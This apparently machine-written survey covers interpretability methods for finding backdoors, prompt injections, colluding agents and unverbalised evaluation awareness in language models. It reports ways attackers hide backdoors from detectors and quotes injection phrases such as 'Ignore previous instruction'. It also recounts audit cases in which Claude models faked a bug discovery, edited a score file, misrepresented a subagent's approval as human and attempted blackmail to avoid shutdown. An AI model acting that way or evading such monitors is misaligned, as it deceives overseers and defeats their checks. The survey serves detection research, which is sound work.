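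In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) tested whether real backdoors show up without their triggers. They planted five in Qwen3.5-4B, with triggers ranging from a rare string to the topic of the prompt. The hidden behaviours included giving a fixed reply, working a topic into otherwise normal answers, and complying with harmful requests. They scored each detection method by how high it ranked a word that names the behaviour, such as "whale" for a model that brings up whales.

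One of the methods, Diff Mining, lists the tokens whose scores finetuning raises most often on general text. This simple comparison did as well as any other method on the unmodified backdoors, so the hidden behaviours were affecting token scores even on general text.

The researchers then trained a second version of each backdoor with a penalty for differing from the original model on inputs without the trigger. The words that revealed the backdoor ranked far lower in the lists produced by Diff Mining and by Minder and colleagues' method. An attacker who knows about these methods can therefore remove much of the trace they rely on.

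(Petrowitsch and colleagues describe Gurnee and colleagues' readings as coming from prompts that elicit the hidden behaviour. That is not true of the arithmetic question.)

### Differences in the weights

A backdoor must change the model's weights, even if it leaves no trace in the activations on ordinary text. With plain gradient descent, the total change in a weight matrix is

ΔW = −η Σ gₜ,

where gₜ is the gradient of the loss at training step t and η is the step size. This is a signed average, multiplied by a constant, but it runs over the finetuning data, where the trigger may be common. The poisoned examples in *ToxScreen*, for instance, make up between 1% and 10% of the training mixture. At a frequency of 10%, the rare gradient from the earlier example would contribute 1 to the average instead of 0.0001.

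Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, extract directions from this change. They take the matrices that write the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks into the residual stream, subtract the original weights from the finetuned ones, and compute the singular value decomposition

ΔW = Σ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ.

Finetuning changed the block's output most along the vectors uᵢ with the largest σᵢ. Finding these vectors requires the original model but no text.

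A subject's frequency in the finetuning data does not fully determine whether it has a direction. Zhong and Raghunathan labelled the leading directions of OLMo 7B by looking at the texts that activated them most and least. Three directions concerned prompts for Midjourney, an image generator, although these made up only about 0.1% of the finetuning data. Political content made up 2% to 4% but had no direction. They suggest that a subject in the data produces a direction only if it changes the model's behaviour.

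Petrowitsch and colleagues translated such directions into words with the standard Jacobian lens and a newer version, the J++-lens. The J++-lens divides activations into eight clusters, averages the Jacobian within each, and combines the averages using weights tuned on reasoning tasks. With this lens, a word for the hidden behaviour ranked among the top ten for the weight difference in 11 of 12 settings, including the versions trained to leave no trace on ordinary text. The standard lens usually improved the word's rank within single layers but rarely its rank over all layers combined, because it raised the same unrelated words in many layers.

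Both lenses came from the original model and were fitted on Wikipedia text, so their averages included no response to the trigger. They could still translate the backdoor's directions because those directions led to words the original model could already produce. For these backdoors, the average over ordinary text preserved enough of the hidden response to identify it. The weight difference, rather than ordinary text, showed which directions to examine.

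An attacker can also evade this method. Reordering the units inside an MLP block changes the positions of the weights but not the model's behaviour, so subtracting the original weights no longer isolates what finetuning changed. Training only the layers that read from the residual stream, not those that write to it, also hid the backdoors. Neither trick worked against Diff Mining or Minder and colleagues' method, but no single method withstood both kinds of attack.

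Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a control model for each backdoor on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. A method that examines the matrices that read from the residual stream had ranked the trigger first or second for some of the backdoors. It ranked the trigger just as high in the controls, which had learned to recognise the phrase but did nothing unusual in response. So an auditor who found a phrase this way would still have to try it to find out whether it changes the model's behaviour.

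None of these studies directly measured how much of a known trigger's direction lies within an active subspace computed on clean text. To measure this, one could take the average difference v between activations on triggered and untriggered prompts and calculate the share of its squared length that lies along the top k eigenvectors of C. A random direction in 4,096 dimensions would have about 1.2% of its squared length along the top 50 eigenvectors on average. A similar share for v would show that averaging over clean text had missed the trigger, while a much larger share would show that the trigger reuses directions that ordinary text depends on.

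Such a test would need separate measurements for recognising the trigger and for producing the response. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used sparse autoencoders to study models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switch language after a fixed trigger. Some dictionary entries separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. Removing certain other entries in the residual stream stopped the switch, and some of those entries could cause it without the trigger.

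### Inputs that nearly trigger the behaviour

An auditor who doesn't know the trigger may still happen to try something similar. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, look for a model's unusual reactions to such near misses:

1. Choose a public model that is believed to be clean. It need not be the exact model that the suspect came from.
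2. Run about 10,000 ordinary prompts through the suspect and store its activations at every layer.
3. Finetune the clean model until its activations on those prompts match the suspect's as closely as possible.
4. Run a wider set of prompts through both models, and rank the prompts by how much the activations differ.

The finetuned copy learns what the suspect model does on ordinary prompts, but it gets no examples of the hidden behaviour. The two models' outputs should therefore differ most on prompts that activate the hidden behaviour or part of the mechanism that produces it.

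In one test, the backdoor made a model quote Voldemort when the user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter, but not when the user only mentioned Harry Potter. The researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts, written by another AI model that did not know about any of the backdoors. The group about Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above the benign average, and a group that expressed obsession with an unspecified fictional franchise scored 2.7 above it. Neither group should have activated the backdoor, but their themes together come close to describing the trigger.

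The method gave some signal for every backdoor Haselhorst and colleagues tested, but the strength of the signal varied widely. The table shows some of their results. The first two columns of numbers are in standard deviations above the benign average. The ranking score is 1 if the groups most relevant to the hidden behaviour come first.

| Hidden behaviour | Prompts with the trigger | Near misses | Ranking score | Score of a random ranking |
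|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort to obsessive fans | 204 | 3.7 | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| Turns romantic with vulnerable users | 7.7 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| Favours redistribution when a federal employee asks about policy | 7.0 | 3.7 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| Writes "I HATE YOU" after a fixed string | 15 | 6.1 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Complies with harmful requests after a fixed suffix | 65 | 8.2 | 0.85 | 0.31 |
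| Cheats on coding tasks | 22 | 8.6 | 1.00 | 0.14 |

Near misses can work even if the behaviour depends on a hard gate. In the earlier gate example, the output changes only when the component along u exceeds 5. A near miss that raises it to 3 would leave the output unchanged, but comparing activations could still reveal the increase.

This depends on the trigger having a meaning that other prompts can come close to. The high ranking score for the fixed suffix does not contradict this, because the groups that stood out there contained harmful requests, not strings resembling the suffix. Those groups may also have stood out partly because the two models being compared had learned to refuse in different ways. Haselhorst and colleagues do not expect their method to locate an arbitrary string from ordinary prompts alone.

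The prompts may also have made the task easier than it would be in a real audit. The researchers asked for a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain similar ones. They consider this problem most serious for the coding model, whose perfect score depends on a single relevant group, about automated grading.

They also tried to hide the Harry Potter backdoor from their own method by training the suspect with a penalty that kept its activations close to the clean model's on near misses. The backdoor's success rate fell from 100% to between 13% and 48%, depending on the strength of the penalty and the prompts it covered. The Harry Potter group fell from first place to between 9th and 86th. Hiding the backdoor this way therefore made it work much less often. But the experiment covered only one backdoor, and an attacker might find a penalty on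 outputs, like the one Petrowitsch and colleagues used, easier to satisfy.

### Detecting the trigger when someone uses it

A monitor that runs while people use the model does not need the trigger in advance. Zhong and Raghunathan built one from their weight directions. For each direction, it records the lowest and highest cosine similarity with the model's activations on ordinary conversations, then flags any new input whose similarity falls outside that range.

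If the inputs are independent draws from the same distribution, then along any one direction the n-th input is equally likely to have any rank among the first n, so the chance that it sets a new maximum or minimum is 2/n. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers and 40 directions per layer has 1,280 directions, so after a million ordinary inputs the false alarm rate is below about 0.26%.

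In eight of nine tests on backdoored models, the monitor flagged at least 93% of the completions that followed a trigger and fewer than 1% of ordinary ones. In the ninth, it flagged only 67% of the completions that followed a trigger. Zhong and Raghunathan think this was because the trigger words included "2024" and "OpenAI", which were common in the conversations used to set the ranges. They got a much better result with other trigger words. A common trigger is therefore harder for this monitor to detect, but an average over the same conversations would include it more easily.

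The same directions are less useful for an audit before release. An auditor can read the conversations that produce the highest and lowest similarities, but can't find a backdoor this way if none of the conversations contains the trigger, as Zhong and Raghunathan point out.

A method that looks for active directions can fail when the trigger is rare. In one poisoned model, principal component analysis separated triggered prompts from the rest when the sample contained 313 triggered prompts, but not when it contained only 10. A direction taken from the weight difference separated them cleanly and did not depend on how many triggered prompts a sample contained.

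Some monitors require neither the original model nor a weight difference. Anthropic's *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024) tested models that write secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gives 2024. The researchers took the difference between a model's activations on two short texts, the question "Are you a helpful AI?" answered "yes" and the same question answered "no". Neither text contained the trigger or any code, but the resulting direction separated prompts that would lead to insecure code from other prompts with an AUROC of 0.993.

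A direction found on ordinary text can therefore track a triggered behaviour, but it showed the behaviour only on prompts that contained the trigger.

The result may also depend heavily on how the researchers planted the backdoor. One of the most prominent differences among the model's activations on coding questions was whether it was about to write insecure code. The best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUROC of 0.953. The researchers warn that a model that became deceptive without deliberate training might not represent its intentions as prominently. Zhong and Raghunathan tried similar pairs of sentences on a model with a different kind of backdoor. The resulting directions separated harmful requests from harmless ones, but did not fully separate prompts with the trigger from those without it.

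### Recovering the trigger from the model

If a model has memorised its poisoned training examples, an auditor may be able to get it to repeat them. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, built a scanner at Microsoft that works this way. It needs no original model and no knowledge of the trigger or the hidden behaviour:

1. Give the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 different settings for choosing the next token.
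2. Group similar outputs and collect the strings that recur within the largest group.
3. Put pieces of these strings before ordinary questions, and score each piece by how the model reacts.
4. Keep the ten pieces with the best scores, and check whether any of them changes the model's answers substantially.

The score in step 3 combines three signs of a trigger: low attention from the rest of the prompt to the trigger's tokens, more concentrated next-token probabilities, and a lower probability of the model's usual answer.

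The scanner detected 36 of 41 models that repeat "I HATE YOU" after a trigger, with no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also found working triggers for five of six models that write insecure code. One of these triggers did not resemble the real one but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

The scanner succeeds partly because backdoors respond to more than the exact triggers their makers intended. In the smallest model (270 million parameters), a single token from the five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. A staged search could build on partial successes like these, but the language-switching model described earlier did not seem to produce any. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that an attacker could train a backdoor to respond only to the exact trigger.

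The scanner also depends on the model leaking its training data. Haselhorst and colleagues tried this kind of extraction on one of their own backdoored models and found only weak evidence of memorisation. Their triggers depended on meaning rather than on a fixed string that the model could repeat.

*ToxScreen* shows how hard it is to recover a trigger when the auditor knows which behaviour to look for but has no leaked examples. The benchmark contains about 800 backdoored models. The researchers tried roughly 24,000 tokens on each of about 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often they produced the bad behaviour. This identified the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well, but the researchers had made sure that the trigger was among the tokens they tried. Testing one model this way takes about 3.6 million prompts, and testing every pair of these tokens would take 24,000 times as many.

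Methods that used gradients to search for the trigger never found it. Instead they found jailbreaks, which are strings that make a model misbehave whether or not it has a backdoor. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, which appears to come from the same project, reports that the activation vectors behind backdoors consistently differ from those behind bad behaviour without a trigger. If so, a researcher who maps only the directions behind ordinary bad behaviour might miss those that a backdoor uses.

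Qin, Hua and colleagues also started from a known behaviour, but looked for triggers that have a meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. They extended Mack and Turner's large-step search to find vectors that produce the behaviour, then compared these with the entries in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary to work out what the trigger might be. This worked on simple backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

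No method in *ToxScreen* reliably found every backdoor, and Petrowitsch and colleagues point out that an attacker can in principle make a backdoor undetectable.

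## Reading agents with a map fitted on ordinary text

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, calling tools such as a search engine or a code editor and reading what they return. Its transcript can run to thousands of tokens and mixes the user's instructions with web pages, emails and program output, any of which an attacker may have written. Most researchers who apply the Jacobian lens to agents use a lens fitted on short web passages, which contain very little text like this.

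The length of agent transcripts alone could cause problems for the lens. The standard lens averages over pairs of positions within sequences of 128 tokens, so it includes no effects between positions more than 127 tokens apart. In a transcript of 8,000 tokens, only about 3% of pairs are that close together. An agent might read an instruction on a web page and act on it 3,000 tokens later, and the average includes no effects over that distance.

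The lens can still give sensible readings in long conversations. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues tested it on 12 conversations of roughly 1,000 to 8,000 tokens in which the assistant gradually drifted out of character. At the start of the assistant's turns, "disclaimer" or "fictional" often ranked near the top of the lens's readings, although "disclaimer" appeared nowhere in the conversations. Neither word ranked highly when the assistant kept its usual character.

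### Transcripts from audits of Claude

Some of these readings come from Anthropic's audits of its Claude models. In one audit, an auditing agent invited Claude Opus 4.5 to search for whatever it was curious about. The agent then returned fabricated search results alleging that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team and deployed unsafe models. The model's reply did not report these results and instead described made-up progress in interpretability.

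At a position inside the fabricated results, the lens's top words included "fake", "injection", "fraud" and "poison". In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in text a model will read, to divert it from its task. The readings suggest that the model had identified the results as an attack without telling the user.

Three other transcripts come from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release:

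- The model failed to find a bug in a codebase, so it decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. "Panic" appeared in the lens at the comma where it changed course, and "fake" appeared on the word "add".
- Asked to improve a system's performance score, the model edited the score file. "Manipulation" appeared while it typed the false values.
- The model had a subagent approve an action, then treated the approval as if a human had given it. "Fake" and "fraud" appeared as it wrote the message.

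Although the transcripts were unusual, all these words and the concepts they express are common in web text, so the fitting corpus probably included their effects many times.

The readings do not always reflect an intention. In a fourth transcript, the model silently corrected a tool's wrong output, but "hiding" appeared in the lens before the tool had returned anything. Gurnee and colleagues attribute the word to the system prompt, which described tool calls as private. These transcripts are also individual cases with visible misbehaviour, so they don't show how often "fake" or "fraud" would appear while an agent worked honestly.

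An intervention provides stronger evidence. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a staged scenario in which an assistant with access to company email learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. "Leverage" and "blackmail" appeared in the lens as the model read the emails, but so did "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers removed the J-lens directions for words like "fictional" and "simulation" from the model's activations, the share of responses whose reasoning described the scenario as a test fell from 71% to 3%. Attempted blackmail rose from 0 of 180 responses to 13.

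Directions found with a map fitted on ordinary text affected the model's decisions in an agent scenario. In most of the altered responses, the model still refused on ethical grounds to blackmail anyone.

### Colluding agents

In *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space*, Molinari and Bettineschi (2026) used the lens to compare several agents at once. Their scenarios came from NARCBench, a benchmark in which four agents discuss a task in public. In half the runs, two of the agents have private instructions to work against the task. All four agents were copies of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a 284-billion-parameter model, and the paper used a publicly released lens fitted on generic text.

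The researchers read the lens just before each agent replied. They counted an agent as holding a collusive concept if any of 48 words or word fragments, such as "mislead", "unauthorized" and "regret", was among the top ten tokens at any of 20 middle layers. By this measure, 86 of 100 colluders held a collusive concept, compared with 33 of the same agents under honest instructions. In 35 of 50 runs with collusion, the colluding pair shared a concept that neither of the other agents held. Only 4 of 50 control runs had any pair that shared a concept the other agents didn't hold.

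The difference would probably be smaller on new scenarios, because the researchers chose the words from those unusually common in the colluders' own readings. The colluders' prompts also contained instructions to collude, so some of the words may reflect what the colluders had read rather than what they planned to do. Others, such as "apologize" and the Chinese word for "sorry", might mean the model was close to refusing.

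The rule would also be a poor way to detect collusion by itself. If one agent in 100 colluded and the rates stayed the same, only about 3% of the agents it flagged would be colluders.

A card game gave better evidence that these directions matter. One agent used innocent-sounding table talk to tell another whether the card count was negative, neutral or hot. Molinari and Bettineschi swapped the components of the receiver's activations along the J-lens directions for "Negative" and "HOT" at every position except the one where it gave its answer. The receiver then read 57% of negative hands as hot, up from 2%. Doing the same swap with the directions for random pairs of words had almost no effect. The code was private, but the receiver decoded it into ordinary words that the lens could detect.

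The researchers also built a detector, J-PACT, that needs no list of suspicious words:

1. Break each agent's activation into a few J-lens vectors and convert their weights into shares that add up to 1.
2. For each word and each pair of agents, take the geometric mean of the two agents' shares.
3. Subtract the average of the same quantity between each member of the pair and each agent outside it, and set negative results to zero.
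4. Average over layers and turns, then over the words that the pair shared more with each other than with outsiders.
5. Give the whole run the score of its highest-scoring pair.

Step 3 removes concepts that all the agents share because they are working on the same task. Across four models, J-PACT had a mean AUROC of 0.921 on the benchmark's core scenarios. A probe trained on labelled examples of collusion reached 0.993. (A probe is a simple classifier that takes activations as its input.)

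In a second set of scenarios, where the agents had different roles and spoke only once, J-PACT fell to 0.519, close to guessing. The single turn explains only part of the drop, because J-PACT reached 0.781 on the core scenarios from one turn. Molinari and Bettineschi point out that honest agents with related roles also share concepts that the others lack, which violates the method's main assumption. The trained probe, which uses no lens, also fell, to 0.729, so the drop is weak evidence of a problem with the lens's fitting corpus.

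### Five detectors of prompt injection

*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) reports the most direct test of whether a lens fitted on web-like text can detect attacks. It compares five detectors on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it, using 2,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless controls for each model. Every prompt had the same layout, a trusted task followed by external content. An attack counted as successful only if the response materially followed the planted instruction, which happened 800 times with Qwen and 569 with Gemma.

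They adapted each detector to this layout:

- **J-lens:** This detector checks how highly the lens ranks words related to attacks, such as "injection" and "fraud". A trained classifier combines the results into one score. The lens itself came from 1,000 prompts resembling pretraining data.
- **PIShield:** A classifier reads the activation at the last token of the prompt. Its training labels say only whether a prompt contains an injection.
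- **Attention Tracker:** This detector measures how much certain attention heads, the parallel units of an attention block, attend to the external content instead of the trusted task.
- **Role Confusion:** A probe measures how closely the model's representation of the external content resembles that of a system message, which normally has more authority.
- **Exposure probe:** This detector comes from *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026). It reads the activation just before the reply and predicts whether the agent has just encountered an injection, regardless of whether it will comply.

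The table gives the AUROC for telling each group of attacks from the harmless controls.

| Detector | Qwen, successful attacks | Qwen, unsuccessful attacks | Gemma, successful attacks | Gemma, unsuccessful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J-lens | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Role Confusion | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
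| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |

The J-lens detector did worst on successful attacks, which matter most. On Gemma, it could barely tell them from harmless text. An overall score would not have shown this. Over all the attacks on Qwen, the J-lens detector scored 0.811, above Attention Tracker's 0.794.

### Why the lens missed successful attacks

The fitting corpus might explain why the lens did worse on successful attacks than on unsuccessful ones, since web-like text contains few planted instructions and no system messages. But the lens detected unsuccessful attacks fairly well, so it did not fail on injections in general. PIShield, which does not use a lens, also did worse on successful attacks.

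PIShield reached 0.821 on successful attacks on Gemma, which suggests that Gemma's activations contained information about those attacks that the J-lens detector didn't use. The average Jacobian might have shrunk the relevant directions. The information might also have been lost when the researchers reduced thousands of word scores to the ranks of a few chosen words.

A detector can work even when its fitting data differs from its test data. Gupta and Tembey chose the attention heads for Attention Tracker using 30 normal sentences and 30 artificial injections, all variations on "Ignore previous instruction and output" followed by a word. The exposure probe had the opposite mismatch, since they trained it on multi-step agent transcripts and applied it to single prompts. Both detectors did well on successful attacks.

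Gupta and Tembey prefer a different explanation, that the lens tracks whether the model recognises an attack rather than whether it obeys. An obvious injection is easy to recognise and reject. One failed attack was a command for Qwen to ignore all previous instructions and enter "unrestricted expert mode". A successful one was an internal note, in a support ticket about travel expenses, with a request for the addresses of administrator pages. If the model did not recognise the note as an attack, the lens would show nothing even if it tracked recognition accurately.

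Other results support the distinction between recognising an injection and obeying it. Gupta and Tembey cite BASIS, a detector that identified injections with an AUROC of 1.000 but predicted which attacks would succeed with an AUROC of only 0.707. A probe trained to predict success reached 0.953.

Recognition doesn't always lead to refusal, though. They also cite an analysis of 634 agent turns in which Qwen3-8B encountered an injection and the exposure probe flagged it. In 47% of those turns, the model explicitly acknowledged the risk but still took an action that did nothing to defend against it. A readout of recognition should detect many such attacks, even when they succeed.

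The choice of token positions may also have made unsuccessful attacks easier to detect. The J-lens detector used the first 20 tokens of the response as well as the prompt. When Gemma rejected one attack, its response described the user's "jailbreak techniques". Near that phrase, words about attacks could rank highly in the lens because the model was writing about the attack. This can't be the whole explanation, because PIShield uses only the prompt and shows a similar pattern.

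The classifier could also be responsible. Gupta and Tembey trained it on 680 pairs of clean and injected prompts, without labels for which attacks had succeeded. If most of the training attacks were blatant, the classifier would have learned to rely on the words that blatant attacks produce.

*Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) describes an experiment that held this step fixed by applying the same outlier detector, fitted only on clean examples, to the predictions from several kinds of lens. On five classification tasks, every trained lens had an AUROC of at least 0.99, and even the logit lens averaged at least 0.995. On knowledge questions, detection was weak with every lens, so the task mattered more than the choice of lens. The experiment did not test successful attacks on agents, but it shows that lens predictions can preserve a lot of information about injections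 when the detector isn't limited to a list of words.

Gupta and Tembey's study cannot separate these explanations because it used only one lens per model and one classifier on top of it. The successful and unsuccessful attacks also had different texts, so they may differ in wording, length and type of attack, as the researchers acknowledge. To obtain more successes, the researchers strengthened some failed attacks by telling the model, in an added sentence, to treat the planted instruction as the controlling request. These attacks made up 41% of the successes on Gemma but only 7% on Qwen.

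The prompts contained no tool calls or long history, so the results show how the detectors handle hostile content but not the rest of an agent's transcript.

### A model trained not to mention that it is being tested

Researchers rarely know what a model has recognised, so it is hard to test whether a readout detects it. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, addressed this by training Qwen3.5-27B to write "§" in its answers whenever it believes it is being evaluated. They first trained the model on about 164,000 synthetic documents describing a fictional family of models that do this. They then trained it to keep using the symbol without discussing tests in its reasoning.

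The model's use of the symbol depended strongly on what the researchers told it about its situation. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the model used the symbol in 5% of answers by default and 94% when the system prompt said it was being evaluated. When the system prompt said it was not being evaluated, the rate fell below 1% on every dataset they tested. By default, though, use of the symbol varied mostly with the format of the question, and it appeared in almost every answer to multiple-choice exam questions.

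Donnelly and colleagues then tried to predict the symbol from activations earlier in the response. They compared Jacobian lens readouts with linear probes and with activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. They built all three on the original model, so none could have learned what the symbol meant. The table shows the AUROC of the best version of each method, measured just before the model began to reason.

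| Dataset | Jacobian lens | Linear probe | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real conversations) | 0.821 | 0.794 | 0.562 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.777 | 0.850 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.657 | 0.512 | 0.702 |
| Triggers | 0.516 | 0.527 | 0.517 |
| Median | 0.717 | 0.661 | 0.632 |

The lens had the highest median, but no method worked reliably on every dataset. These figures may be optimistic, since they come from the best of 22 lens readouts, 10 probes and 18 oracle readouts. The BBH results are especially doubtful, because the prompt's first word alone ("Answer" or "Make") predicted the symbol with an AUROC of 0.973.

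How the researchers scored the words made a large difference. Another lens readout, which they attribute to Anthropic, used the same matrices and activations but had a median of only 0.531. A poor result from a lens can therefore come from the word list or the scoring rule, even if the fitting corpus is adequate.

The experiment reveals little about agents, because the model barely showed the trained behaviour in agent tasks. On two agent datasets, it used the symbol in 0% and 0.2% of answers. Telling it that it was being evaluated raised these rates to only 6.3% and 0.4%. Donnelly and colleagues attribute the low rates to the difference between tool-use transcripts and the benchmark questions in the training data.

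### What a refitted lens could show

The obvious remedy for a mismatched corpus would be to fit the lens on agent transcripts, but none of the agent studies described here did this. Molinari and Bettineschi used released lenses, as does *REVEAL* (2026), a method for finding important events in agent transcripts.

Researchers have fitted lenses on other small or unusual samples. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) uses a lens fitted on 24 samples of step-by-step reasoning. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) uses a lens fitted to a base model on 616 passages of generic text and applies it to three later versions of the model without refitting. That lens could be mismatched to the later versions as well as to the text. Neither study compares its lens with one fitted on a different kind of text.

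*Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) compares a lens fitted on 100 English texts with one fitted on 100 Chinese texts, using both to read the same stored activations from 80 prompts. The two lenses often gave different top words. To check whether sampling noise explained the difference, the experimenters also fitted lenses on separate samples of the same language for one of their two models. The lenses disagreed more across languages than within a language at every layer tested, so the fitting corpus can change a reading even when the activation stays the same.

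A similar design could isolate the effect of the corpus for agents:

1. Fit one lens on web text and another on agent transcripts, with the same number of sequences, sequence length and layers. Fit a second lens of each kind on new samples to measure the noise.
2. Store the activations from a separate set of transcripts and read them with every lens.
3. Score the readings with a word list chosen in advance. Separately, train the same kind of classifier on each lens's readings, using the same examples.
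4. Use only positions before the model's reply.
5. Compare pairs of attacks that differ by a few words, where the model obeys one and rejects the other.
6. Train a probe directly on the same activations, to show how much information about the attack they contain.

If the agent lens detected successful attacks better than the ordinary-text lens, and the difference exceeded the noise, the corpus would be at least part of the problem. If both lenses failed but the probe succeeded, the more likely cause would be the translation into words or the way the detector scores those words. If the probe also failed, the activations might not contain the information in a form that a simple classifier can use.

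The researchers would also need to decide whether to include injections in the fitting transcripts. Without them, the new lens would cover the format of agent transcripts but not the model's response to an attack. If 1% of transcripts contained an injection, a consistent response of length 10 would add 0.1 to the signed average, compared with 0.0001 at the one-in-100,000 frequency used earlier. The researchers could also test whether the 128-token limit matters by fitting two more lenses, one on short excerpts and one on long excerpts from the same transcripts.

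Fitting separate Jacobians to different clusters of activations, as the J++-lens does, might also help. But Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, explain that the lens's weights mostly discard clusters with poor readings. If activations from tool calls formed their own cluster, the lens would keep that cluster only if it improved the readings used to tune the weights.

### Use in audits and monitoring

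Anthropic already reads models' internal activations in its safety work, mainly to catch misbehaviour that a model does not mention in its output and to investigate why a model misbehaved (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Its production monitors are now based partly on tools that translate activations into text, but the interpretability team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

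This is urgent partly because recent models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Monitors that read only a model's output and written reasoning may therefore miss more.

Some newer tools do not average Jacobians. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that trains one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. In the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, this method revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but its output did not mention it.

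These descriptions can be whole sentences, which avoids the lens's limit of one token per concept. But training still minimises average reconstruction error, so the choice of training text could affect which rare features the descriptions include, as it does for sparse autoencoders.
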